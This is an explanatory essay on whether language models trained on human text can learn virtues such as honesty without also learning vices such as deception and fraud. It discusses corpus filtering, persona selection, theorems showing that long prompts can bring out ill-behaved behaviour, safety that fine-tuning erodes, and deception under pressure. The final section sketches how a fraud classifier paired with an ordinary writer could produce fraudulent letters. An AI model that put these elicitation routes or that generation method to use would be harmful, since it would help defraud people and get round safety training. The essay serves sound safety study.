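# Whether human virtues and vices can be separated in AI models trained to imitate people

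## What a language model takes over from human writing

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on models of this kind. Before such a model can answer questions, it has to learn to continue an enormous collection of human writing. In that writing, some people are honest, patient and fair, and others lie, flatter, bully and cheat. The collection also includes a great deal that novelists, judges, victims and some swindlers have written about lying and cheating.

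Companies that build AI assistants want models that learn honesty from human text without also learning to lie. Whether this is possible is an open question in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm. One obvious remedy is to remove examples of bad behavior from the text before training. But a model trained without examples of scams may be poor at spotting them, and kindness and manipulation may draw on the same skills. The answer depends largely on what a model learns from human text and how it learns it.

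### Predicting the next word

Training begins with its longest stage, *pretraining*. Developers assemble a very large body of text, called the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that the real next token gets a higher probability. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes its function as predicting what is likely to come next in a sequence of tokens, supposing the sequence came from the same source as the public text of the internet. To write a paragraph, the software draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the prediction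 again.

People come into this procedure only because they wrote the corpus, and it is hard to predict how a passage will continue without some idea of who is writing and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story completed by a base model from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. To produce that ending, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know, what David wants, and what a man in his position might do about it. A *character*, in this sense, is a kind of author or speaker the model can write as, such as a con artist, a tabloid columnist or a helpful assistant.

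Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from A-type authors, who believe one set of propositions, a third from B-types, who believe a different set, and a third from O-types, who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labeling the author types. The articles it generated fell into nearly the same thirds, with 31% fitting an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type, so the network had not blended the three types into one.

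Andreas also examined the network with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to test whether they encode a concept. The probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activations halfway through articles it had not seen. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, an early example of what researchers now call steering. Real corpora are far messier, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors much less cleanly.

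A model's *imitation prior* is the range of behaviour it has learned from predicting human text, before further training narrows that range. In statistics, a prior is what one expects before seeing the evidence. At the start of a text, a base model could continue as many different characters, and fewer remain possible as the text goes on. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. When the user gives up, the model names an object, but if the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

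### A sum over characters

A formula makes this more exact. Write $x$ for the text so far (the context), $y$ for a possible continuation and $c$ for a character:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

The probability of a continuation is the sum, over all characters, of the probability of that character given the context times the probability that this character would continue that way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with "concept" in place of "character", to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. No real model does, but this weighted average is the optimum of next-word training on text from mixed sources. *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on generating tables of data, makes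 the same point and adds that the model need not work out explicitly which source it is dealing with. The sum describes the model's outputs and does not require the model to contain a list of characters.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each character, $P(c \mid x)$, is the share of the corpus that the character wrote multiplied by the probability that the character would write the context $x$, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

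Suppose fraudsters write 2% of the text in a corpus, and a prompt opens with a line, about an unclaimed inheritance and a small release fee, that fraudsters are 30 times as likely to write as other authors are. The relative weights are 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 for fraudsters and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for everyone else, so the probability that a fraudster wrote the line is 0.6 / 1.58, or about 38%. A model trained on this corpus would continue as a fraudster in about 38 of 100 samples, even though fraudsters wrote only 2% of its training text.

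*Filtering* means removing text from the pretraining corpus, usually by a classifier's score. A developer can filter by subject, which removes text about a field such as weapons biology, or by manner, which removes text because of how it treats people, whatever its subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a real case, mostly of filtering by subject. It used lists of terms to find discussion of AI systems, and the lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The developer in the invented example filters by manner and removes 95% of the fraudulent text and nothing else. The fraudster's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.03, and the chance of a fraudulent continuation drops to about 3%.

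The drop is large, but it rests on a single suspicious line. Suppose the prompt goes on, and each new line is again 30 times likelier from a fraudster:

| Suspicious lines in the prompt | Chance of continuing as a fraudster, full corpus | Same chance after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 38% | 3% |
| 2 | 95% | 48% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96% |

Filtering cut the fraudster's weight by a factor of 20, but one more suspicious line multiplies it by 30, so with these numbers a single line more than undoes the filtering. More generally, Xie and colleagues prove that the weight of every concept that doesn't match the prompt shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, provided the concepts are distinct enough. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorise, applies the same kind of calculation to the writing styles of individual authors. It also cites Wolf and colleagues for showing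 that, under some technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any component of the mixture. The Xie proof assumes that no concept starts at exactly zero. A character with zero weight would stay at zero however long the prompt, but a filter that lets through 5% doesn't reduce the weight to zero.

Filtering also has a drawback. The arithmetic so far assumes that the model already knows how fraudsters write, but it has to learn this from examples, and in a corpus of a million documents the filter cuts the examples of fraud from 20,000 to 1,000. The factor of 30 has to come from the same examples, since a model can give a line more weight under "fraudster" only if it has learned how fraudsters' lines differ from other people's. A program that warns people about suspicious letters would use the same ratio, so in this simple picture the ability to continue a fraud and the ability to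 recognise one depend on the same estimate. Real models may well be able to learn it from other sources, such as court reports and consumer advice, which the formula doesn't rule out.

### Why the virtues arrive by the same route

The formula doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. An honest bookkeeper and a swindler each have a share of the corpus and a way of continuing a text, and the model learns both by getting better at predicting what each would write next. Pretraining has no separate step that teaches decency. Shanahan and colleagues describe the corpus as one that "encompasses all human behaviour, good and bad".

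Honesty is the virtue with the best evidence here. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model can learn to tell truth from falsehood in unlabelled text because truthful sources resemble each other, for instance in their formality and in agreeing on certain facts. The model comes to treat these sources as one character and unreliable sources as another. To test this, they took Alpaca, a model that already had some training in following instructions, and trained it further on truthful answers to questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On held-out questions with no factual connection to the training ones, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Human raters judged fewer answers truthful in all three cases, but the pattern was the same. Two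 control runs on ordinary question-and-answer data produced no improvement, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

A single trait seems to have shifted, as readily towards dishonesty as towards honesty. However, "no" is often the right answer in that test, so a model could have learned to say it more. The researchers' linear probe is weaker evidence. It predicted from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 65%. This is above chance but far from reliable, and the researchers suspect that the probe picked up on style or on false assumptions in the question.

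Researchers tested where a model's truthfulness comes from by training tiny models from scratch on equations by made-up authors, each of whom used the true or the false meaning of various arithmetic operators. In one version, some authors were truthful about every operator. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no group of generally honest authors. Probes could predict truthfulness on unfamiliar operators in the first version, but did so less well in the second. This suggests that a model acquires a general disposition to tell the truth when its data includes recognisably truthful people, with recognisably untruthful ones for contrast.

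Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this dependence further with a thought experiment in the discussion under his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). If everyone on the internet and in every book who said they would be honest then immediately lied, training a model to follow a text that begins "I will be honest" would teach it to lie. Developers can get good conduct from a model by describing it only because the description and the conduct mostly go together in human writing.

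### From base model to assistant

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant with chosen behaviour. Developers typically feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the responses they like. According to the plain-language account in Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the Assistant is a character that the model only role-plays before post-training, and post-training adjusts how that character responds. Marks and colleagues hold that the base model's characters remain after post-training, which mostly selects from them and refines the selection.

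In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes an experiment that shows how strong that selection can be. His team trained a chat model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or a favourite composer. Like the suspicious lines in the fraud example, each fact was weak evidence on its own, since plenty of people like Wagner, but only Adolf Hitler fitted all 90. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his political views. The training data had carefully left those views out, so they must have come from pretraining.

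Some writers doubt that the characters a model plays fully explain its behaviour. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects that predicting a person doesn't usually turn the predictor into that person, and that a model's humane behaviour is a mask over something unknown and not very human. Shanahan and colleagues think there is nobody behind the mask, only "role-play all the way down". Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their own account is. The disagreement matters a good deal for what a very capable system might do in the long run, but less to someone who has just received a fraudulent letter, since the harm is the same whether the letter came from a character or from something hidden behind the character.

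The imitation prior also affects a model's behaviour after post-training. Tice and colleagues define an *alignment prior* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character, where "aligned" means roughly in keeping with what its developers and users intend. It is the part of the imitation prior for one character, in their case an AI assistant. They pretrained models on corpora that differed only in their content about AI, and identical post-training reduced the resulting differences in behaviour but did not eliminate them. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they acquired in pretraining.

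## The argument that vice cannot be removed without removing virtue

Post-training leaves part of the imitation prior in place, so a developer who wants an honest assistant may prefer to deal with lying earlier, by keeping it out of the corpus. One argument says that this would take out the honesty as well. It has four premises:

1. Honesty, empathy and moral judgment require the ability to recognise deception, cruelty and manipulation.
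2. To recognise these vices, a model needs an internal picture of them good enough to predict them.
3. A model that learns by imitation gets that picture only from text that shows or describes the vices.
4. Given the right prompt or further training, a model that can predict a vice will act it out.

The conclusion is that an imitator has both virtue and vice, or neither.

To protect a man who shows it the inheritance letter from the fraud example, an assistant has to predict that the writer will ask for a second fee once the first has arrived. The ability to predict that second letter also lets the assistant write it.

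Premises 1, 2 and 4 together imply that any imitator with moral judgment can also act viciously under some conditions. They don't imply that a vicious model must have virtues, so the argument rules out a model with only virtues but not one with only vices. The premises therefore don't quite support "both or neither". Premise 3 adds that if a developer filters out text depicting vice, the model loses its picture of vice, then its ability to recognize vice, and then the virtue that depends on that ability.

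The conclusion that the model "has" a vice also goes beyond premise 4, which is only that someone could get the model to act it out. *Knowledge of vice* is the ability to recognise, explain or predict vicious conduct, while a *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. Plato and Aristotle disagreed about how closely the two are connected.

Premise 1 is most convincing for moral judgment, since someone who can't tell manipulation from advice can't judge either. It seems less convincing for honesty, because a person can report what they believe without understanding liars.

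### Who has held the premises

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a worry that a model may need to know undesired material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. They credit this worry to Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short blog post about training an anti-racist language model. Wu says a developer can either delete racist documents before pretraining, or keep them, use pretraining to give the model knowledge, and then train it to argue against a racist thesis when a user asks for an essay defending it. He prefers to keep the documents. He offers what he calls a very imperfect analogy: parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than shelter the child from it.

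The analogy implies the worry, but the post never states it. One of Wu's other arguments counts against premise 3. He expects better models to infer the intent behind a racist essay even if their pretraining data contained no similar intent, so filtering that data should work less well as models improve. If he is right, deleting the text won't remove the vice, and probably won't remove the ability to recognise it either.

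Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, come closer to accepting the first three premises outright. Their models were worse at resisting harmful requests when trained on only the safest text. They think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They too compare the model to a child, who first encounters violence and injustice in homes and classrooms where adults can explain them.

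Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, reach a similar position by another route. They study *toxicity*, meaning abusive or hateful language as scored by an automatic classifier. Earlier findings indicated that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. If the model will keep its knowledge of toxicity anyway, they suggest strengthening that knowledge so that the model has better "self-awareness" when its own output turns toxic. They note that people often give offence because they are unaware of the many ways to do so. This applies premise 1 to the model's own output, in which it has to recognise the vice.

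O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering text related to biological weapons out of a corpus had a lasting effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that filtering backfires. They speculate that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour only when the behaviour is a propensity, such as abusiveness, that takes no precise knowledge. They expect filtering to work for exact scientific facts, which come from a small subset of documents. Lying and bullying are propensities in this sense, so the argument still applies to most vices, though forging a banknote probably depends more on exact facts.

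Premise 4 has a separate history. Nardo's 2023 forum essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Critics replied that much of the evidence came from one misbehaving chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, which may simply have had poor post-training.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more careful version. They reduce the sum over characters to two parts:

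$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_{+}$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ is the ill-behaved part, $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ the well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some trait, such as politeness. The main assumption is that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Each further sentence from $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ must, on average, raise the log-likelihood ratio of $\mathbb{P}_{-}$ to $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ by more than a fixed positive amount $\beta$. If this holds, then for any $\alpha$ above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score arbitrarily close to that of its ill-behaved part, or below it.

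The logarithm matters a good deal for anyone hoping to make vice merely rare. As with the suspicious lines in the fraud example, each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part, here by about $e^{\beta}$, so the two parts become equally likely after roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

sentences. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 1%, that takes about 9 sentences. If post-training cuts $\alpha$ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, it takes about 18. Wolf and colleagues also report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training that rewards responses people prefer, makes the undesired behaviour more distinguishable. That would raise $\beta$ and shorten the prompt, which is roughly what Nardo claimed. The theorem assumes a fixed mixture, though.

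None of these writers combines all four premises. Wu, Maini, Li and their colleagues want models to learn about vice in some form because they think training can still produce good conduct. Wolf and colleagues show why that conduct may not be secure, but make no claim about what virtue requires.

### Impossible or only costly

The claim that virtue and vice are inseparable can mean that separating them is impossible (the strong version) or that it has significant drawbacks (the weak version). Both versions use the same premises, but those premises have to establish much less to support the weak one.

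| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virtue needs recognition | No virtue survives without it | Virtues work worse without it |
| 2. Recognition needs prediction | Always | Better prediction usually means better recognition |
| 3. Prediction needs vicious text | Such text is the only source | Such text is the cheapest source |
| 4. Prediction allows acting out | No training can prevent it | Preventing it takes effort and sometimes fails |

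A single counterexample to any premise defeats the strong version of the argument. Rathi and Radford come close to providing one, since they removed medical text from pretraining and could still train the models to refuse medical questions. But they argue that toxicity is harder because a model can detect that medical words are unfamiliar, whereas abusive text mostly uses words that appeared in harmless contexts in its training data.

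The weak version survives counterexamples of this kind because it claims only that deleting vicious text and keeping it both have drawbacks. If the first three premises were false even in their weak form, developers could delete vicious text and lose nothing, and if premise 4 were false in its weak form, they could keep all of it without risk. Someone who accepts the weak version can still think separation is worth attempting, and would want to know how much recognition a given filter destroys and how much effort it takes to keep a known vice in check.

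### The proposal to remove every example

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a forum post written as a final project for an AI alignment course, takes the opposite view. It proposes removing or rewriting training text that shows deception, power-seeking and similar conduct, so that models are safer "because they never learn these harmful behaviors".

The method uses an existing language model to score each piece of the corpus, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to be deceptive. The developer sets two thresholds, removes text above the higher one, and has the model rewrite text between the two to be honest while keeping its general meaning. Developers can choose which behaviour to target. The post's cost estimate is $187,500 for a corpus the size of GPT-3's, about 4.3% of what that model cost to train.

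The post accepts something very like premise 4. It argues against relying on post-training because harmful knowledge "remains latent within the model", where an adversarial prompt can reach it. It agrees with Wolf and colleagues that suppression is fragile, and concludes that the model should never acquire the knowledge. But as in the fraud example, a filter that lets some deceptive text through leaves the ill-behaved part with some weight.

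The post also concedes much of the weak version of the argument. In answer to a likely objection, it says that a model trained without deceptive language might become less effective at detecting deception. An appendix infers from an earlier experiment on toxicity that such a model "would likely be a poor judge of deception". The post treats this as a loss to measure against the gain in safety. Nobody had measured either when it appeared, because its writer had no time to train a model. The writer asked others to try, starting with two small models that differ only in whether their corpus went through the editor.

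The proposal is unclear about whether to remove text that describes deception or only text that is itself deceptive. Its instructions target deceptive text, which would spare a court report about a fraud, but its appendix refers to omitting knowledge of deception, which would exclude the report too. If such reports stay in, the model still has text that describes the vice, and premise 3 gives no reason to expect it to lose the ability to recognise fraud.

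### Four things "separate" can mean

A claim that virtue and vice are separable, or inseparable, may be about the training text, the model's internals, its behaviour, or its behaviour after further training or pressure. Separating them at one stage doesn't guarantee that they will be separate at the next.

Virtue and vice are separable in the training text if a developer can sort the vicious material from the rest. This is difficult because both can appear in the same document, as when a judge's ruling quotes a swindler's letter in full. Even a good sort can leave enough behind to teach the model what the developer wanted to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that users could get some basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even though it was trained on English documents with only occasional scraps of French. Nobody has shown that models learn manipulation from scraps as easily as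 they learn French, but quotations are a likely way for them to do so.

Virtue and vice are *apart inside the model* if its internal directions for vicious concepts overlap little with its directions for other concepts. The degree of overlap is called *entanglement*, and a clean corpus can increase it. Li and colleagues trained a toy network on sequences from several artificial sources. The patterns from a source with few examples overlapped more with the rest, and the overlap fell as examples from that source increased. By analogy, a model that has read very little abuse may represent abuse in a way that overlaps with something harmless.

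*Apart in behaviour* means that the model acts on the virtues and not on the vices. Li and colleagues also trained larger models on a clean web corpus plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Linear probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. But without intervention, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text grew, so a clearer internal concept of toxicity did not make them behave better.

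Behaviour also depends on the situation. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats deception as something a model does under particular conditions, such as pressure from a user. The paper asks a model the same question neutrally and under pressure, and counts the model as deceptive if, under pressure, it contradicts a truth that it reliably states otherwise. A test that used only the neutral version would miss this deception.

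Finally, a separation between virtue and vice may not last through later training or pressure. Maini and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model goes along with. They describe the rate as near zero for a model that was pretrained on ordinary, uncleaned web text and then given safety training. After a little more training on harmless school mathematics problems, the rate rose to 38.8%. (They also say that it nearly quadrupled, which would put the starting point closer to 10% than to zero.) A model pretrained on rewritten and labelled text reached only about 8% after the same mathematics training. That is a large improvement, and it fits the weak version of the argument better than the strong one, but it falls short of the complete removal that Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires.

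## Knowing what a vice is and having it

Premise 1 (virtue requires recognizing vice) and premise 4 (whatever can predict a vice can be brought to act it out) are partly claims about concepts, and philosophers have long debated whether they hold for people. Plato's dialogues contain an argument close to each, and Aristotle drew a distinction that blocks premise 4.

### The judge who learns about crime late

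In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and Glaucon discuss who would make a good judge. Glaucon suggests that the best judges, like the best doctors, have had the widest acquaintance with good and bad cases. Socrates agrees about doctors, and even thinks a doctor should have had many diseases himself, since he cures bodies with his mind and a sickly body leaves his mind intact. But he argues that a judge works on other minds with his own, and would damage it if he spent his youth among criminals and committed crimes himself in order to recognize other people's. Socrates thinks a judge should learn about evil late in life, by watching it in others: "knowledge should be his guide, not personal experience".

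Socrates admits that this makes good people easy to deceive when young, because they have no examples of evil in their own souls. The experienced criminal has the opposite problem. He is impressively cautious among other criminals but looks foolish among honest people, because he suspects everyone and has no example of honesty in himself to compare them with.

The ratio of 30 in the fraud example rested on two estimates, one of how fraudsters write and one of how everyone else does. Plato's innocent youth misses frauds because he lacks the first, and his old criminal raises false alarms because he lacks the second.

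Plato therefore accepts premise 1 for judges, but he does not think the dependence is mutual. His Socrates says that a virtuous person can in time come to know both virtue and vice, while a vicious person can never know virtue. The claim about vicious people seems too strong, because whoever wrote the letter about the unclaimed inheritance had to know how an honest solicitor sounds to persuade anyone to pay the fee.

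His remedy also requires good character to come before the study of vice. Ordinary pretraining has no such order, since a model is trained on a swindler's letter and the judge's ruling on it in the same stage.

Milton's *Areopagitica*, a 1644 argument against licensing books, goes much further than Plato. It holds that people in this world know good through evil, and that someone who has never understood what vice promises and rejected it is blank rather than pure. It adds that virtue and vice are made of the same material, so expelling one would expel just as much of the other. This is very nearly the "both or neither" conclusion, but its reasoning is about merit. If virtue consists in refusing something attractive, a person who has never been tempted has earned no praise. That person might still behave perfectly well, though, and a developer would be content with that.

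The same argument implies that filtering a model's training text may not remove a vice, since a covetous man who loses all his money is still covetous. The comparison is weak for language models, because the man was covetous before he lost his money, whereas a model gets its dispositions from the text that a filter would remove.

### Whether the best liar is the person who knows the truth

An early form of premise 4 appears in *Hippias Minor* (Plato, in a 1926 translation). Hippias, a travelling teacher, claims that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that these are two opposite kinds of man. Socrates responds with an example from arithmetic, in which Hippias is an expert. Hippias could give the true answer to three times seven hundred better than anyone. He could also give a false answer more reliably than anyone, because an ignorant man who tried to lie might say 2,100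 by accident. Socrates concludes that the same person is most able to tell the truth and most able to lie.

The same is true of tests. Someone who knows nothing will get about 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right by guessing. Someone who gets all 100 wrong must know the answers just as well as someone who gets all 100 right.

Socrates goes on to argue that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't run fast, and that the same is true of a singer who sings out of tune on purpose and a doctor who knowingly harms a patient. If justice is also a power or a kind of knowledge, the soul that does wrong deliberately must be better than the soul that does wrong by mistake. It follows that the man who does wrong on purpose, if there is such a man, is the good man. Hippias says he can't agree. Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either, and the dialogue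 ends soon afterwards.

The arithmetic part of the argument looks sound, and it reverses the direction of premise 1, since the vice here depends on knowledge that the virtue uses. A developer who wanted a model incapable of lying about sums would have to build one that couldn't do them. But the final step goes wrong, and Aristotle gives the reason in *Nicomachean Ethics*. The same branch of knowledge covers a thing and its contrary, but a state of character produces only one of the two. Being healthy, for example, makes a person walk as a healthy person does, never as an unhealthy one does.

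Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, printed in *The Complete Aristotle*, explains why knowledge is different. Something hot can only heat, but a doctor who knows what health is also knows what the loss of health would be, and can therefore bring about either. Socrates's conclusion would follow if justice were a skill like medicine or running, but justice is a state of character.

Aristotle also discusses the popular belief that a just man is at least as able to act unjustly as anyone else, since he could easily wound a neighbour, and a brave man could easily throw away his shield. He grants that they could do these things, but says that playing the coward means dropping the shield out of a certain state of character, just as practising medicine means using the knife in a certain way. He contrasts virtue with craft for the same reason. A well-made product is good in itself, but an act can look exactly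 like a just one without being done justly.

Something other than knowledge has to determine whether the doctor heals or harms. Aristotle argues that thought leads to action only when it aims at some end, and that choice requires desire as well as reasoning. On this account premise 4 leaves out a step, because the ability to predict a vice leads to vicious action only when something supplies the aim. For a base model the prompt supplies the aim, which can be anything.

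By Aristotle's standard, a base model knows a great deal but has no character. It is harder to say whether post-training gives it one. Aristotle writes that a good man will never voluntarily do bad actions, a standard few people would meet. A post-trained model may not meet it either, because Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that a model that still assigns any probability to ill-behaved text will produce it after a long enough prompt.

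### Four relations to a vice

"Knowing" a vice can mean recognising it when it turns up, explaining why someone would act that way, or portraying it convincingly. Being disposed to the vice is a further matter. Four people show how far these come apart:

| Person | Recognises the vice | Explains it | Portrays it convincingly | Is disposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered child | Rarely | No | No | No |
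| Fraud investigator | Usually | Yes | Often | No |
| Novelist writing a murderer | Not necessarily | Yes, for the character | Yes | No |
| Reformed con artist | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Formerly |

A sheltered child tells the truth and shares her toys, so a simple sort of virtue can exist without any recognition of vice. But it protects nobody, and she might reply to a scam letter promising an inheritance. It may also be too early to call her virtuous. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, calls vice the privation of virtue, meaning the lack of it in something that could have it, and adds that some people are neither good nor bad. A developer who removes every trace of vice from a model might end up with one that is neither.

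A fraud investigator is like Plato's judge, who knows vice without having it. She can predict what a swindler will ask for next and explain why his victims pay. She could write his follow-up letter herself, and perhaps has done so for a training course. None of this gives her a tendency to defraud people.

A novelist can write a murderer whom readers find completely believable and still fail to recognize a real one. Most readers have never met a murderer, so a portrait can convince them without being accurate. Language models are trained on many novels, and some of what they have learned about villains will be believable but inaccurate.

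The reformed con artist still has the skill to deceive, but he has lost the disposition or now resists it. Developers hope post-training will produce a model like him. His friends might still hesitate to leave him alone with their savings, and Maini and colleagues' result gives some support to similar caution about models. Their safety-trained model complied with far more harmful requests after a little further training on school mathematics.

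A person can probably explain a vice without feeling its attraction. Someone who is strongly tempted by a swindle but refuses seems to have what Aristotle calls continence, a mixed state that falls short of virtue. Some later philosophers in his tradition think that for a fully virtuous person the money doesn't count as a reason to swindle at all. Even if they are right, a perfectly honest investigator could probably still understand swindlers. She can know that money attracts them without being attracted to it herself, and she can reason from smaller acts of dishonesty, such as padding an expense claim or lying to avoid a quarrel.

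In *The Republic*, Socrates says that everyone, even a good man, has a lawless nature that shows itself in dreams, and he calls the worst man "the waking reality of what we dreamed". But he doesn't think dreams are enough for understanding a tyrant. To judge whether a tyrant is happy, he wants someone who has lived in the same house and seen him without his stage costume, because someone who saw only the outside could be dazzled by it, as a child would be. So explaining a vice takes closer acquaintance with it than spotting it does, and for a model that learns only from text, that would presumably mean more detailed text.

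### Honesty, empathy and judgment

Premise 1 names honesty, empathy and moral judgment together, but they depend on their opposites to different degrees.

Honesty in its simplest form means saying what one believes, and the sheltered child can do that without knowing what a lie is. People want more than this from an adviser. In the short story about Linda and David, David could have written his lukewarm reference without a single false sentence. To see that such a letter is dishonest, or to avoid writing one, a person has to understand how true statements can leave a reader with a false belief. Full honesty therefore requires knowledge of deception.

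Lying depends more on honesty than the reverse. People could go on speaking honestly in a community without liars, but a reliable liar has to know the truth, as Hippias found, and his lies work only where people mostly expect the truth. In the world Steven Byrnes imagines, where everyone who promised to be honest lied straight afterwards, the promise would soon stop fooling anybody.

Empathy doesn't require cruelty. A nurse can feel for a patient with kidney stones although nobody has been cruel to him. Cruelty doesn't require empathy either, if empathy includes concern, but it does require perceiving suffering, since a person who hurts others without noticing is careless rather than cruel. Aristotle's remark about knowledge applies here, because people can use the same perception to relieve suffering or to make it worse. A developer who removed this perception to prevent cruelty would lose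 empathy too. How much empathy and cruelty share in people is a question for psychological experiments.

The dependence is strongest for moral judgment, because telling right from wrong requires an idea of wrong. Here the dependence is also mutual, at least between the concepts, because the idea of wrong makes little sense without some standard that the wrong act fails to meet.

Aristotle's remarks about contraries could undermine Premise 3, which says that an imitator's picture of vice must come from text that shows or describes it. If vice is only the lack of virtue, a sheltered judge who knew virtue thoroughly could recognise vice without studying it. In Aristotle's example, if good bodily condition is firmness of flesh, then bad condition must be flabbiness. This inference works when things vary along a single scale, but advice can go wrong by being mistaken, hasty, selfish or manipulative,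 and knowing that it falls short of good advice doesn't settle which of these it is. Manipulative advice is even harder to catch this way, because the manipulator has tried to make it look good.

The ratio in the fraud example requires an estimate of how fraudsters write, which a program that had read only honest letters would lack. The program could tell that an honest person was unlikely to write the inheritance letter, but it could also rate an honest letter from a frightened widow writing in her third language as unlikely. It couldn't distinguish unusual letters from fraudulent ones, so it would protect people from fraud partly by ignoring honest letters like hers.

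So premise 1 is close to true for moral judgment about manipulation. Such judgment requires fairly detailed recognition of manipulation, but it doesn't require any tendency to manipulate. A manipulator has to predict what his victim will consider fair, and he can do that without making any moral judgment of his own.

### When predicting is already doing

In people, then, a virtue may require the ability to recognise a vice, but never the vice itself. People can recognise many things they can't produce. For example, an art expert can spot a forged painting without being able to paint one. But a language model recognises a style by how well it can predict it, and it writes from the same predictions. The objection is that, for an imitator, recognising a vice and portraying it are therefore the same ability.

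Plato saw a version of this danger. In *The Republic*, Socrates distinguishes narration, in which a poet reports what someone said, from imitation, in which the poet speaks as that person. Homer begins the *Iliad* by reporting that the priest Chryses begged Agamemnon to return his daughter, and then speaks as Chryses himself. Socrates rewrites the speech as narration to show that a poet can convey it without imitation. He says the city's guardians should treat vice like madness, as something "to be known but not to be practised or imitated", because imitation that starts in youth grows into habit.

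A next-word predictor can't follow this advice, since it learns only by imitation. When it reads a court report about a fraud, it learns to imitate the court reporter, who is a better person to imitate. But the report still contains a good deal of information about the fraud, perhaps enough for someone to reconstruct the letter, just as a capable poet could turn Socrates's summary back into a speech by Chryses. Training experiments could test whether models can do the same.

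Socrates also describes a performer who will imitate anything, including thunder, creaking wheels and barking dogs. If he came to the city, the citizens would honor him with myrrh and a garland, then send him somewhere else. A base model is this kind of imitator, but companies want to keep it and use it for work.

One way out might be to give the recognising to a separate program, a classifier that scores letters and can't write any. But such a program, combined with an ordinary fluent writer, is very nearly a writer of frauds. Write $r(x)$ for the number of times likelier a line $x$ is to come from a fraudster than from anyone else. By the definition of that ratio,

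$$P(x \mid \text{fraudster}) = r(x)\,P(x \mid \text{others})$$

The right-hand side contains only the classifier's ratio and a model of ordinary people's writing. To use it, a person would generate many candidate lines from the model and keep each one with a probability proportional to its ratio. If no line has a ratio above 30, this takes about 30 candidates for every line kept, or about 300 for a ten-line letter. Generating whole letters before scoring them would take up to 30^10 attempts, or roughly 600 trillion.

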